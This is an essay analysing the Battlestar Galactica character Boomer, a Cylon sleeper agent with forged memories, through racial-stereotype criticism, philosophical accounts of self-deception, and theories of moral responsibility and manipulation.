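According to The Rumpus' *Racism Is a Reboot* (2020), Boomer and the other Eights are the only East Asians on the show. Juliana Hu Pegues (2008), in *Miss Cylon*, connects the two Sharons, Boomer and Athena, with different stereotypes of Asian Americans. The unaware Boomer resembles the "model minority", the hard-working outsider who fits in. Athena, who at first sets out to deceive, resembles the "yellow peril", an old fear of Asians as a hostile mass. The division isn't strict, since The Rumpus quotes Pegues calling Boomer "the epitome of yellow peril". Both labels can fit Boomer because she is a well-liked officer who turns out to be working for the enemy.

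Eve Bennett (2012), in *Techno-butterfly*, argues that Boomer's sleeper plot echoes a stereotype of East Asians as conformist and robotic, with motives that make no sense in human terms. The crowd of identical Eights aboard the basestar reinforces this. Athena's story is closer to *Madame Butterfly* and *Miss Saigon*, in which an Asian woman loves a Western serviceman, has his child and kills herself. Pegues points out that the series changes that ending, since Athena has Helo shoot her so that she can wake up among the Cylons and bring their daughter home. Bennett adds that Athena is not an obedient wife and argues with Helo when she disagrees.

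The producers cast the series without regard to race, so these readings are better evidence about the finished show than about anyone's intentions. Bennett's comparison with robots suits Boomer better than Athena, whose motives are easy to understand once she has a lover and a child to protect.

### The Final Five

Boomer's lover, Tyrol, and her interrogator, Tigh, are also Cylons, and neither knows it. They belong to the Final Five, along with Tigh's wife Ellen, Roslin's aide Tory Foster, and Samuel Anders, a resistance fighter from Caprica who marries Kara Thrace.

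The episode "No Exit" (2009) explains where the Final Five came from. About 2,000 years earlier, they lived on Earth among an older people who were also Cylons. The Los Angeles Times (2009) recap describes them as colleagues at a research facility, where they reinvented "organic memory transfer", the basis of resurrection. After a nuclear war destroyed their world, they woke up in new bodies aboard a ship and set off to warn the Twelve Colonies against making the same mistakes. They arrived during the first Cylon war and, in return for peace, gave the robot Cylons resurrection and built eight humanoid models for them. One of the eight, Cavil, later wiped out another, Daniel, which left seven models plus the Five.

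Cavil resented his makers for giving him human weaknesses. To make them suffer, he replaced their memories with false ones and sent them to live among humans. He also removed the other Cylons' knowledge of his makers' identities, though Battlestar Wiki notes that the series never makes clear whether he erased it or only blocked it.

Boomer's ignorance made her a better agent, but Cavil imposed ignorance on the Five as a punishment. He had no mission for them, which may be why they have no trigger. Ellen does betray the human resistance when the Cylons occupy New Caprica, a planet where the survivors have settled, but Cavil gets her to do it by threatening her husband's life, which would have worked on a human too.

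The writers of the early episodes weren't planting hidden commands in Tigh or Tyrol for viewers to find, because Moore didn't invent the Final Five until the third season, when the writers needed a reason why Baltar would see only seven models aboard a Cylon ship. He didn't choose Ellen as one of them until the fourth.

In "Crossroads, Part II", which aired in March 2007, four of the Five have been hearing music that nobody else can hear. Tyrol and Anders think they know it from childhood, although their childhoods are as false as Boomer's. When the fleet loses power, the four follow the music to a gym aboard *Galactica*, find that they all know the words (the song is Bob Dylan's "All Along the Watchtower"), and conclude that they are Cylons. When a Cylon fleet appears, they go back to their posts, worried about what they might do there, although the music came with no orders.

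In the next episode, "He That Believeth in Me", Adama orders Tigh to launch every fighter they have. Tigh imagines drawing his gun and shooting him, and realises it didn't happen only when he notices that Adama is still giving orders. The editors hid the cut, so viewers are briefly fooled too.

Tigh's fear that he might harm Adama makes sense because he has seen Boomer do it. She was a trusted officer who cared about Adama, and she thanked him just before she shot him. Tigh is Adama's oldest friend, but he can no longer be sure that his affection would stop him from doing the same. His long record of not harming Adama is some comfort, though Boomer had never harmed Adama before she shot him either.

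Anders has more reason to worry about hidden programming. During the same battle, a Cylon Raider scans him, his iris glows, and the attacking force withdraws. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 1* says the following episode puts his fear to rest. Something in him did respond involuntarily, but the response saved the fleet.

From this point on, the four deliberately hide what they are, until Tigh confesses to Adama in "Revelations". Foster decides that Cylons are superior and urges Tyrol to switch off his guilt, while Tigh insists that grief is human. None of the four becomes violent on a hidden command. Among the Cylons who don't know what they are, only Boomer does, and she is the one East Asian character in the group, which lends Bennett's reading some support.

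Ellen learns that she is a Cylon after Tigh poisons her for betraying the resistance. When she resurrects, all her old memories return, whereas Boomer's resurrection did not restore the memories of the agent who had boarded the transport at Troy. Even with those memories back, Ellen is soon drinking and making trouble for Tigh again.

### Baltar's brain scan

Baltar makes the opposite mistake to Boomer's. He is human, but Moore planned for him to fear he was a Cylon. He has some reason to wonder, since he talks to Head Six, a Cylon nobody else can see. In "Home, Part II", she tells him she doesn't come from a Cylon chip in his brain and that he is simply crazy. She dares him to have a scan, and the ship's doctor finds nothing unusual.

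The scan is good evidence that Baltar has no chip, but it does little to show that he is human, because humanoid Cylons are flesh and blood and ordinary examinations don't expose them. Boomer correctly suspected that she was a Cylon, and Baltar talked her out of it with a false test result. He is wrong to suspect the same of himself, but an honest test can't completely reassure him.

Thrace ends up in a similar position. Lee Adama, the commander's son, saw her die, but she returns at the end of the third season, sure that she has been gone only six hours. She has passed the Cylon test, but Roslin still thinks she is a Cylon. Thrace later finds her own burned body on Earth. Olham's double makes a similar discovery in "Impostor" when he finds the real Olham's body, though there the discovery sets off a bomb.

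### Boomer's second deception of Tyrol

After her resurrection in "Downloaded", Boomer tries to persuade the Cylons to be less hostile to humans. She later tells Tyrol that New Caprica, which became a brutal occupation, was her way of setting things right after she shot Adama. By the fourth season she lives with Cavil's faction and has sided with him against her own model in a Cylon civil war.

Boomer then arrives at *Galactica* with Ellen, whom she seems to have rescued from Cavil. Adama locks Boomer up. Cylon rebels allied with the humans want to try her for treason, and Tyrol realises that they will probably execute her.

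According to Battlestar Wiki's *Someone to Watch Over Me*, Boomer next shares a "projection" with Tyrol, an imagined place with which Cylons can surround themselves. It is the house they once planned to build together, now with a bedroom for a daughter. Tyrol knocks out another Eight, leaves her in Boomer's cell and helps Boomer escape. Boomer beats Athena, ties her up and takes her place. Helo mistakes Boomer for his wife, and she has sex with him while Athena watches from a toilet stall. Boomer collects Hera from day care and hides her in a box, which Tyrol helps to lift into a Raptor without knowing that the child is inside. When Boomer jumps away, she tears a hole in *Galactica*'s hull.

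Tyrol had protected Boomer once before, after the bombing of the water tanks. Both times he helped her without understanding what she had done, and the ship suffered for it. After the bombing she was as confused as he was and told him everything she knew, but this time she knows what is in the box and lets him carry it.

Boomer's feelings for Tyrol may still be real. She says that she built the house in her mind after Cally shot her and went there every day. She also asks him to leave with her, although Cavil would need all of the Five to rebuild resurrection and has little use for only one of them. Contributors to Battlestar Wiki take the invitation as a sign that she loves him, which is plausible, but she still deceives him about the escape. Tyrol turns her down, and after he learns about the kidnapping, he runs through the imagined house and finds nobody there.

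In the series finale, Boomer changes her mind and returns Hera to her parents. She expects Athena to kill her, and Athena does. The humans and the rebel Cylons have already destroyed the resurrection system, so this time her death is permanent.

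## Does some part of Boomer know what she is?

For most of the first season, Boomer would sincerely say she was human. But when Baltar finds her with a gun, Head Six, a vision only he can see, tells him, "Deep down, she knows she's a Cylon. But her conscious mind won't accept it." George Dunn quotes this exchange in his chapter of Eberl's collection and takes a similar view, describing Boomer as two factions at war with each other.

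If Six is right that some part of Boomer knows what she is, Boomer is hiding the truth from herself as well as from her friends; otherwise, she is honest but misinformed.

### Signs that she half knows

Six is an odd witness. She also predicts that Boomer will carry out her mission in the end, and Boomer shoots Adama in the next episode. But Baltar has already seen the result of the blood test, so Six needs no special insight to call Boomer a Cylon. If Six exists only in his imagination, her remark about what Boomer knows is only his guess. (The finale, four years later, makes her something closer to an angel, which would give her more authority.)

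In the same conversation, Boomer tells Baltar that she sometimes has "dark thoughts". These could come from a hidden part of her, but they would also be natural in a human who had once woken up beside a bag of explosives with no memory of the night before.

The word "CYLON" on Boomer's locker mirror would be much stronger evidence that part of her knows what she is if she wrote it herself. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Six Degrees of Separation*, she desperately rubs the yellow letters off with her hands and says it isn't true. *The Story So Far*, a recap special covering the first two seasons, attributes the writing to another crew member. In *The Plan*, Boomer's knowing side suspects that she did it herself. If a crewmate wrote it, the scene shows only that somebody else had suspicions and that Boomer couldn't bear them.

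Boomer strokes the captured Raider and advises Tyrol to treat it less like a machine and more like an animal. When Thrace tells it to "giddy up", it powers up. Battlestar Wiki notes that the tune Boomer hums to it in the next episode is a Korean children's song, which Athena later hums to her daughter. The song sounds like a Cylon memory, but Athena has Boomer's memories, so both could know it from the invented childhood on Troy. Thrace, who isn't a Cylon, works out how to fly a Raider without being taught, so Boomer's feel for Raiders doesn't show that any part of her knows she is a Cylon.

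Boomer's relief at Baltar's false result shows that she was afraid the test would identify her as a Cylon. It also counts against Six's claim that Boomer knows deep down what she is. If she did, she ought to have found the result hard to believe, but she accepts it, at least for a while.

### Honest reasoning from false memories

Most of Boomer's case can be explained without supposing that she secretly knows what she is. She thinks she is human because she remembers growing up in a human family, and nearly everyone relies on memory in this way. The Cylons forged those memories, so her belief is false, but not because she reasoned badly.

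She then handles the evidence rather well, becoming more suspicious as the evidence against her gets stronger and less suspicious when someone she has reason to trust gives her good news. After her first blackout, she tells Tyrol everything. When the evidence points to her as the saboteur, she protests that she "would never do something like that", but her own character, as far as she can observe it, is a fair reason to doubt that she blew up the water tanks. Within a day of the events around the mirror, she visits Baltar's laboratory, demands a test that takes a couple of minutes, and believes the scientist who invented it.

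The meeting aboard the basestar is harder to explain this way. Surrounded by copies of herself, Boomer replies, "I'm not a Cylon. I'm Sharon Valerii. I was born on Troy." She then names her parents, Katherine and Abraham. A careful reasoner might have wondered whether the Cylons had copied a human pilot, but Boomer only recites her biography, which the copies give her reason to doubt.

Moore's original plan, in which Boomer fights against the clues, fits even less well with plain ignorance, because to resist them she would need some reason for not wanting to see where they led.

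### Fooling oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description of self-deception, in which some motive or emotion leads a person to form and keep a false belief despite evidence against it. The person may also behave as if partly aware of the truth. Philosophers disagree about almost everything beyond that.

The traditional account models self-deception on deceiving someone else. A deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets the victim to believe something false, and a self-deceiver is both deceiver and victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* gives the example of William, who has deceived himself into thinking he'll be the next Marcel Proust. On the traditional account, William knows he won't be, and for that reason sets out to make himself believe he will.

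This leads to two paradoxes. The "static" paradox is about William's state of mind once he has deceived himself. As the deceiver he believes he won't be the next Proust, and as the victim he believes he will, but it seems impossible to believe both in full awareness. The "dynamic" paradox is about how he gets into that state. A trick rarely works on someone who knows it's a trick, and William has to know because he is the one playing it. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception, taken literally, is impossible.

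To fit this account, Boomer would have to realise that she was a Cylon and then try to persuade herself that she wasn't. The first season never shows her doing so.

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that comparing self-deception to deceiving others has misled people. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998), he describes Edna, who badly wants her husband, Ed, to be faithful. Ed keeps having intimate meetings with another woman in taverns and cinemas. Edna reasons that a man having an affair would hide it, so the meetings show that he isn't having one. She focuses on whatever supports his innocence, and may even ask Ed for an explanation. An impartial person with the same evidence would conclude that Ed was guilty. Edna never intends to fool herself, but her wish biases how she finds and reads the evidence, so she never reaches that conclusion.

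Mele also lists conditions that are jointly sufficient for entering self-deception: the belief is false, the person has a motive that leads them to treat the relevant evidence in a biased way, this biased treatment causes the belief, and the evidence they have better supports the opposite conclusion. In response to critics, he later added that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance of being wrong and mistakenly regards their own reasoning as sound.

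On the basestar, Boomer comes close. Her belief that she is human is false, the evidence against it is overwhelming, and she has worried for weeks that she might be wrong. She also has a strong motive to resist that evidence, since the people she loves hate Cylons. The main difficulty is what caused the belief. Edna's wish produced or preserved her belief in Ed, but Boomer's belief came from the cover program, before she had a life on *Galactica* to protect. Her wishes can at most have helped sustain it.

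Elsewhere she behaves unlike a typical self-deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who insists that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher and ignores an email about her performance. Boomer goes to the one man who can give her a test result and won't leave without it. The Boomer Moore planned in the series bible is less honest than the one he filmed. She turns away from the clues and tries to start a family, which makes her much closer to the student and a self-deceiver in roughly Mele's sense.

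Tyrol may be a better example. Moore planned for him to investigate what was wrong with Boomer without considering that he might not like the answer. On screen, after her first blackout, he quickly decides someone is framing her. The theory is reasonable that night, but it's also the one he would most like to be true, because he is in love with her.

Mele explains why people are biased in some cases and not in others by how much each possible mistake would hurt them. Parents whose son is accused of treason would suffer terribly if they wrongly believed him guilty, so it takes little to convince them he is innocent. His staff of intelligence agents might also like him to be innocent, but they could be in danger if they wrongly believed it, so they demand more evidence.

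Boomer is in the position of both the parents and the agents. If she wrongly believes that she is a Cylon, she throws away her whole life for nothing, but if she wrongly believes that she is human, her friends may die. This could be why she rubs out the accusation one day and demands a blood test the next. It doesn't explain why she did them in that order, since the consequences of each mistake were the same on both days. José Luis Bermúdez makes a similar general objection, that people can have the motives Mele describes without deceiving themselves.

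Mele's account also suggests a reply to Six. In an example from Amélie Rorty, a cancer specialist named Dr. Androvna believes that she doesn't have cancer, yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that hint at a coming departure. Mele thinks she could do this because she believes there's a significant chance that she has cancer, even if she also believes that she probably doesn't. She doesn't have to know deep down that she has it. Boomer's situation with her gun is similar. She could think that someone should stop her because there's a serious chance she'll kill her friends, even if she doesn't know that she is a Cylon.

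Other philosophers would side with Six. Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández have argued that self-deceivers believe the unwelcome truth but are wrong about what they believe. On this view, Boomer would believe she is a Cylon but think she believes she is human. The usual evidence for such a claim is behaviour that contradicts what the person says, but Boomer's behaviour while she is awake mostly agrees with what she says. She fights to report the water she has found, and she carries a nuclear bomb into a Cylon ship.

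### A second mind

Donald Davidson and David Pears kept the traditional account and tried to avoid its paradoxes by dividing the mind. Davidson pointed out that believing two contradictory things is different from believing a contradiction. Someone can believe that the dentist's appointment is on Tuesday and also believe that Tuesday is free, as long as they never consider the two beliefs together. Davidson proposed that a boundary in the self-deceiver's mind keeps such beliefs apart, and he compared the divided mind to a brain after a lobotomy, perhaps a self-inflicted one. He denied that either side was a separate agent. Pears was more willing to treat the hidden part as something like an agent with its own goals.

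Such a boundary would help with both paradoxes. The person could hold both beliefs without noticing the conflict, and could deceive themselves because the deceived part of the mind would be unaware of the part doing the deceiving. Critics object that this explains a common human failing by inventing strange mental machinery, which Mele calls "psychological exotica".

Experimenters have tested whether people can know something without being aware that they know it. In 1979, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own, and asked them whose voice they were hearing. Some failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin responded as it typically did when they heard themselves. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people held contradictory beliefs. Mele replied that a skin response shows that the body reacted to a voice, which is not enough to show that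 the person believed the voice was their own.

The Cylons built the division in Boomer's mind, so nobody can object that it would require strange machinery. In *The Plan*, her knowing side thinks up the attack on the water tanks, argues with Cavil and has doubts about genocide. This is far more than Davidson's boundary within the mind. It is close to Pears's second agent, or even to the more independent sub-agents that Rorty proposed.

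However, the part of Boomer that knows what she is does little to deceive her. The cover program gave her the false belief, and Cavil restores it with his elephant whenever he has finished with her. The knowing side deceives the crew, but the film never shows it lying to Boomer or steering her away from evidence. It may even have tried to tell her the truth. The biography in Battlestar Wiki's *Sharon (disambiguation)* describes the writing on the mirror as a possible warning to herself, meant to stop the sabotage. If so, the knowing side was undermining the illusion, unlike Pears's hidden agent, which protects it.

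It's also debatable whether there are two agents. The knowing Boomer remembers life aboard *Galactica*, uses her relationship with Tyrol as an argument, and cares about Adama. She seems to be the same woman with more of her memory available. For most of the film the two states take turns, so while Boomer is on duty, her knowledge is more like a memory she can't reach. People sometimes say they know a name they can't recall, but only because they expect it to come back. Boomer can't bring this memory back by trying, and she can't normally act on it.

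The hidden side sometimes seems to act without Cavil. In the Raptor, something stops Boomer from reporting the water while she is fully conscious, and she may have written on the mirror. According to the biography on Battlestar Wiki, her Cylon personality also makes her suicide attempt fail, and Dunn's chapter in Eberl also attributes the failure to her programming. The biography adds that meeting the other Eights apparently triggers the programming before she shoots Adama. The Raptor is the clearest case, since the episodes leave the other three open. Where the hidden side is acting, Six's description is about right. In the rest of the first season, suspicion explains Boomer's behaviour just as well, and that explanation doesn't depend on a film released four years later.

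### Mary's diary

Spreading the deception over time also avoids the paradoxes. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin gave a well-known example in 1988. Mary wants to miss an unpleasant meeting three months away. She knows that her memory is bad and her schedule is full, so she writes a later date for the meeting in her appointment book, expecting to forget that she did. Three months later she checks the book, believes the wrong date and misses the meeting.

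Mary has tricked herself on purpose, but neither paradox arises. She never holds both beliefs about the date at once, because she has lost the true one by the time she acquires the false one. The trick works even though she devised it, because she has forgotten doing so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar story with higher stakes, credited to Roy Sorensen and Bermúdez. An official who has done something illegal destroys the records and forges diary entries and emails, knowing she will probably forget. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults her forgeries and sincerely concludes that she wasn't involved.

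This closely resembles the Boomer of the series bible, who knew her mission before the nap and woke with false records in her head and no memory of why they were there. Like the official, she could then sincerely deny everything under questioning.

Mary, however, forges the entry herself, while Moore doesn't say who wrote Boomer's cover program or whether Boomer had any choice about it. If other Cylons designed it and she agreed to it, they deceived her with her consent, much as a patient might agree to take a drug that will make her forget. If she had no choice, she was their first victim. Mary also wants her false belief to keep her away from the meeting, whereas the Cylons want Boomer's mainly for its effect on other people.

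McLaughlin called Mary's case self-induced deception rather than self-deception. When she opens the book three months later, she draws a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, just as she would if a colleague had written the wrong date. No wish is distorting her judgement at that point. Other critics say such examples lack the inner tension of ordinary self-deception.

By McLaughlin's standard, Boomer at the Academy isn't deceiving herself either, even if she volunteered to become a sleeper agent. She is reasoning honestly from forged memories, and who forged them doesn't affect her reasoning. The tension comes later, on *Galactica*, when she begins to find evidence that contradicts those memories. Mary would feel a similar tension if she noticed that the date in her book was in different ink.

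It's also unclear whether the agent who boarded the transport and the pilot who got off it are the same self. Locke's test is that memory makes someone the same person over time, and by that test they are different people, because the pilot can't remember anything the agent did. The agent would then have deceived someone else, who woke up in her body. The elephant in *The Plan* restores at least one of the agent's memories, which makes it easier to regard them as one person.

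### Trivers's hypothesis

Self-deception may be common, despite looking like a defect, because it helps people deceive others. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested this in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals often gain by deceiving each other, so they also gain by detecting deception. As they get better at detecting it, a deceiver who knows the truth runs a greater risk of giving it away, so one who has hidden the truth from himself is safer. Natural selection should therefore favour some self-deception.

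William von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in a 2011 article. They added that believing one's own story takes less mental effort than keeping track of a lie, and that people are more forgiving when the deceiver turns out to have been sincere.

One objection is that people are bad at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed the experiments in 2006 and found an average success rate of 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50. If ordinary liars usually get away with it, they have little need to fool themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that in most of these experiments strangers judge unimportant lies and can't ask questions, whereas our ancestors had to deceive people who knew them well.

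A second objection is that false beliefs can harm the people who hold them. A man who convinces himself that he's a great fighter may impress his rivals, but he may also pick a fight he can't win. Neil Van Leeuwen has argued instead that self-deception is a by-product of mental traits that evolved for other reasons, in which case it needn't have a use.

Later experiments have given part of the hypothesis fairly good support. In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported two experiments with 688 people in total. After a difficult test, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately, this half overestimated their performance more than the rest did. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, and those whose confidence it happened to raise were more persuasive. Three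 years later, the two researchers and Egon Tripodi studied international debating competitions, which assign people to one side of a question at random. The debaters' beliefs about the facts moved towards the side they had to argue, though less than in laboratory studies.

So needing to persuade others seems to change what people believe, and confidence seems to help them persuade. These experiments can't show that natural selection produced the tendency for this purpose. The results also don't require anybody to know the truth deep down, since biased reasoning of the kind Mele describes would be enough to produce them.

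The Cylons deliberately built into Boomer the kind of self-deception Trivers describes. She can't give away her cover story because she believes it. But her sincerity protects her only from people who judge her by her manner, not from Baltar's detector, which tests her blood.

Boomer's belief that she is human also hurts the Cylons, as Trivers's critics would predict, because she acts on it. In *The Plan*, a drunken Number Six sums up the results for Cavil: "Boomer jettisoned the water, and then, she personally found loads more water." A Cylon who knew what she was could have blown up the tanks and kept quiet about the water she found afterwards.

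## Is Boomer responsible for what her programming makes her do?

When evidence begins to link Boomer to the bombing of the water tanks, she protests that she would never do such a thing. George Dunn's chapter "Being Boomer", in Eberl's collection, is largely about what she could mean, given that she almost certainly did it.

Dunn thinks Boomer can learn whether she is a Cylon from Baltar's blood test only in the way she can learn the colour of her eyes from a mirror, as a fact that anybody could check. But when Boomer asks who she is, she also wants to know how to live and whose side she is on, and no observer can find that out for her. Dunn borrows this distinction from Thomas Nagel, who argued that a scientist could learn a great deal about bats without learning what it is like to be one. Baltar blurs the distinction when he explains that green means "a normal human being" and red means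 "an evil Cylon". Dunn doubts that Boomer would have accepted the second label even from an honest Baltar, since hardly anyone thinks of herself as evil.

Dunn then distinguishes the purpose the Cylons gave Boomer, which is to harm *Galactica*, from the purposes she has herself: to serve the ship, deserve her shipmates' respect and be with Tyrol. He counts these as her own because she endorses them, even if she never chose them at any particular moment. Roslin also believes that a higher power has given her a role, as the dying leader who scripture says will guide humanity to a new home. She is happy to take it on, whereas Boomer finds hers abhorrent.

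### Too weak, or mistaken?

If a person's own ends are only those she endorses, the sabotage might not really be Boomer's. Dunn compares this idea to the teaching of the Manichaeans, an ancient religious sect that believed a good power and an evil power fight over every human being. They taught that the soul belongs to the good power and the body and its passions to the evil one, so a sinner's soul is always the victim. On this reading, Boomer is a loyal human too weak to keep out the invader.

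Dunn points out that people make the same excuse for much smaller things. After Roslin's aide Tory Foster snaps at some reporters, she says she doesn't know why she said it and hasn't been sleeping well. The comparison doesn't help Boomer much, because Foster's temper is her own even when she is tired. An excuse that covered every bad impulse would leave nobody guilty of anything. Excusing Boomer would require a reason why the bombing is less her own act than the outburst is Foster's.

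Dunn's other reading comes from Socrates, who held that people do wrong only because they are mistaken about what is good for them. The Cylons see themselves as the heroes and the shooting of Adama as a heroic act. To them, Boomer's mistake is her loyalty to humans, and a Number Three calls her "a broken machine who thinks she's human". They can't reasonably blame her for her ignorance, though they might put her mind in storage if they couldn't correct it.

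Dunn doesn't choose between the readings. He compares Boomer to the well-known drawing that looks like either an old woman or a young one, and uses Slavoj Žižek's term "parallax gap" for two views that nobody can combine or prove wrong. He thinks there is no real Boomer underneath, but she has the freedom to decide which ends to endorse, which Immanuel Kant considered the core of being a person.

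According to Dunn, Boomer mostly tries to avoid choosing between humans and Cylons. On New Caprica she hopes to bring the two together so that she won't have to. When that fails, she joins the Cylons, more from weariness than conviction. Dunn suspects that when Boomer threatens to break the neck of Hera, who is half human and half Cylon, she is really attacking the part of herself that she has disowned.

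His 2008 chapter follows the story only as far as the third season. It explains rather well what Boomer might have to answer for once she knows what she is. It is less helpful about the first season, because she can't decide anything during a blackout, and in the Raptor she has already decided to report the water when the programming interferes.

### Frankfurt's addict

Harry Frankfurt made the idea of endorsement more precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes his account and its problems. People have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with, so he doesn't act freely in the sense that responsibility requires.

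Boomer in the Raptor is much like this addict. Something is pushing her to set off the explosives under her seat, and she wants to resist it. If it had overcome her, Frankfurt could have said that the act wasn't hers and explained why without appealing to an evil power.

Frankfurt later had to account for people who are torn about which desire they want to win, or who stop resisting a craving only because resistance seems pointless. He therefore required a person to identify with a desire actively and wholeheartedly. The knowing Boomer of *The Plan* falls short of that, since she designs the attack on the water tanks but then admits that she is reluctant to destroy the fleet. But reluctance is a poor excuse by itself, because a soldier who has to force himself to fire on civilians has still decided to fire.

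Frankfurt gives much less weight to where a person's desires come from. He holds that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, she would be responsible for what she did because of it, since nobody controls the circumstances that form them. On this view Boomer deserves full credit for finding the water, even though the Cylons invented the childhood that made her a loyal pilot. A Cylon who wholeheartedly backed her mission would also be fully to blame for it, whoever had designed her.

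J. David Velleman questions why theories of this kind should give one part of the mind, such as a person's considered judgements, the authority to represent the whole person. Boomer has two candidates for that part, the pilot and the knowing Cylon. Each has ends of her own and would disown some of the other's.

### Pereboom's argument, with Boomer in it

Frankfurt looks only at how someone's mind is arranged when she acts. Derk Pereboom thinks it also matters how her mind came to be that way, and he uses cases of manipulation to attack compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true and earlier causes settle everything they do.

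*Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* gives an example of what compatibilists usually require for moral responsibility. Earlier causes have made it certain that a man named Ruppert will steal a car, but he has reasons for stealing it, wants to be the kind of person who does, would respond to good reasons against it, and can take moral considerations into account. Compatibilists would therefore hold him responsible for the theft.

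Pereboom imagines someone who meets all these conditions because somebody else arranged it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If manipulators bring it about that a person does something, she isn't responsible for it, even if she meets the compatibilist's conditions.
2. A person whose act was determined by ordinary causes doesn't differ from her in any way that matters.
3. So if determinism is true, that person isn't responsible either.

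Pereboom supports the second premise with four cases. In each, according to the technology think tank IEET, Professor Plum decides to kill someone named White for his own advantage. In the first case, manipulators control Plum's decisions from moment to moment by stimulating his brain. In the second, they program him long beforehand, and he lives an apparently normal life until the murder. In the third, strict childhood indoctrination makes him who he is. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He thinks the best explanation of Plum's innocence in the first three is that his act traces entirely to causes beyond his control, and that this is equally true in the fourth.

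Boomer's struggle in the Raptor doesn't fit the argument, because she is fighting the impulse and so doesn't meet the compatibilist's conditions. Compatibilists and their opponents can agree to excuse her. The knowing Boomer of *The Plan* fits much better. She has reasons for bombing the water tanks and can argue about them with Cavil, but others designed her mind. If that makes her innocent, Pereboom would say the same of Meier, the human who plotted to kill Adama on Kobol, if Meier's genes and upbringing made his plot inevitable. Meier had no more control over them than Boomer had over her design.

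A compatibilist can reply in two ways. The "hard-line" reply denies the first premise and holds, as Frankfurt does, that a manipulated person who meets the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility is responsible. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the "soft-line" reply is that the agent is responsible in some manipulation cases but not in others, where a plausible condition for responsibility is missing. Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that every workable version of Pereboom's manipulation cases has the same defect, so one soft-line reply answers them all.

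Alfred Mele, who is neutral about compatibilism, has suggested what the missing condition could be. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are psychologically alike when they act. Ann acquired her values in the ordinary way. Someone gave Beth hers by a method that bypassed her ability to assess them, and she can't get rid of them. Mele thinks a compatibilist should hold Ann responsible and excuse Beth.

By Mele's test, the pilot's loyalty to the fleet is mostly her own. It rests partly on forged memories, but she formed it over years of real service and could reflect on it. The impulse in the Raptor bypassed her judgement completely. The Boomer who knows she is a Cylon is harder to classify. The Cylons may have built in her loyalty to them, but she can evidently give it up, because by the end of *The Plan* she no longer wants to continue the genocide.

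Another difficulty is that Beth had values of her own before someone replaced them, whereas a Cylon may have been built with hers. Mele also discusses a case closer to the Cylon's, in which a goddess, Diana, designs a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Nobody overrides Ernie's judgement, since he grows up and forms his values much as anyone else does. Mele concludes that a compatibilist has to accept that Ernie is responsible, however strange that sounds.

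So a compatibilist can excuse the pilot without excusing the agent who boarded the transport at Troy. This seems right, since Athena came from the same design and changed sides, which at least suggests that the design left an Eight able to reconsider. Anyone who excuses a Cylon just because someone built her would also have to excuse Cavil.

### What the pilot did while she was away

Automatism is a criminal defence for people who act without being conscious of what they are doing. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up in the night, drove about 14 miles to his parents-in-law's house, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured her husband. He said he had been sleepwalking. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict in 1992.

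If we had only the first season's evidence, Boomer could use this defence for the water tanks. Parks drove across a city without being conscious, so she could plausibly have stolen and placed the explosives in the same state. She would have more trouble proving that she did. She remembers nothing, but a man who remembers nothing after a night's drinking may have known what he was doing at the time.

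*The Plan* rules out the defence, because somebody was conscious and planned the job with Cavil. Boomer would then need to argue that this was somebody else. Robin Grimsley made a similar argument in Ohio in 1982, saying that another of her personalities had been driving drunk. The appeals court held that only one person had been driving, and that she was responsible because whichever personality was in control was conscious and acting voluntarily.

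John Locke would have disagreed with the court, because he wrote that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep didn't share one consciousness, punishing the first for the thoughts of the second would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. The side of Boomer that knows she is a Cylon remembers the pilot's life, but the pilot can't remember what that side does. It seems fair to blame the knowing side for the bombing and not the pilot, though jailing one would mean jailing the other.

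Being under orders is a weak excuse for the knowing Boomer's blowing up the tanks. She disobeyed Cavil's order to die in the attack, so she could evidently refuse him when her own life was at stake. She has a somewhat better excuse for shooting Adama, because she did it under pressure from Cavil and, if the teasing Number Six is right, deliberately failed to kill him.

### What she kept to herself

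Boomer's guilt is most justified for what she does while fully awake after the bombing in "Water". She knows about her blackout and the missing explosives and tells Tyrol about them, but she doesn't tell Adama and keeps flying armed spacecraft.

The law also has a parallel for this. In 1956 New York's highest court held that Emil Decina, who had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and killed four children, could be guilty of criminal negligence. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he could still be guilty because he knew he was liable to seizures and chose to drive. Boomer knew of only one blackout, but the next one might have killed everyone on the ship.

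Her silence has consequences in "Litmus", where, as *Mark Watches 'Battlestar Galactica'* puts it, her lies and Tyrol's begin to compound. Sergeant Hadrian, who investigates the suicide bombing, suspects them both of helping the Cylons. Socinus goes to the brig for a lie he told to protect Tyrol. If Boomer had reported her blackout after "Water", the investigators would have had a much better idea where to look.

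Boomer's programming probably doesn't excuse her failure to warn Adama. It made her struggle to report the water she had found, but it didn't stop her from telling Tyrol about her blackout, or later from telling Baltar that she was afraid of hurting someone.

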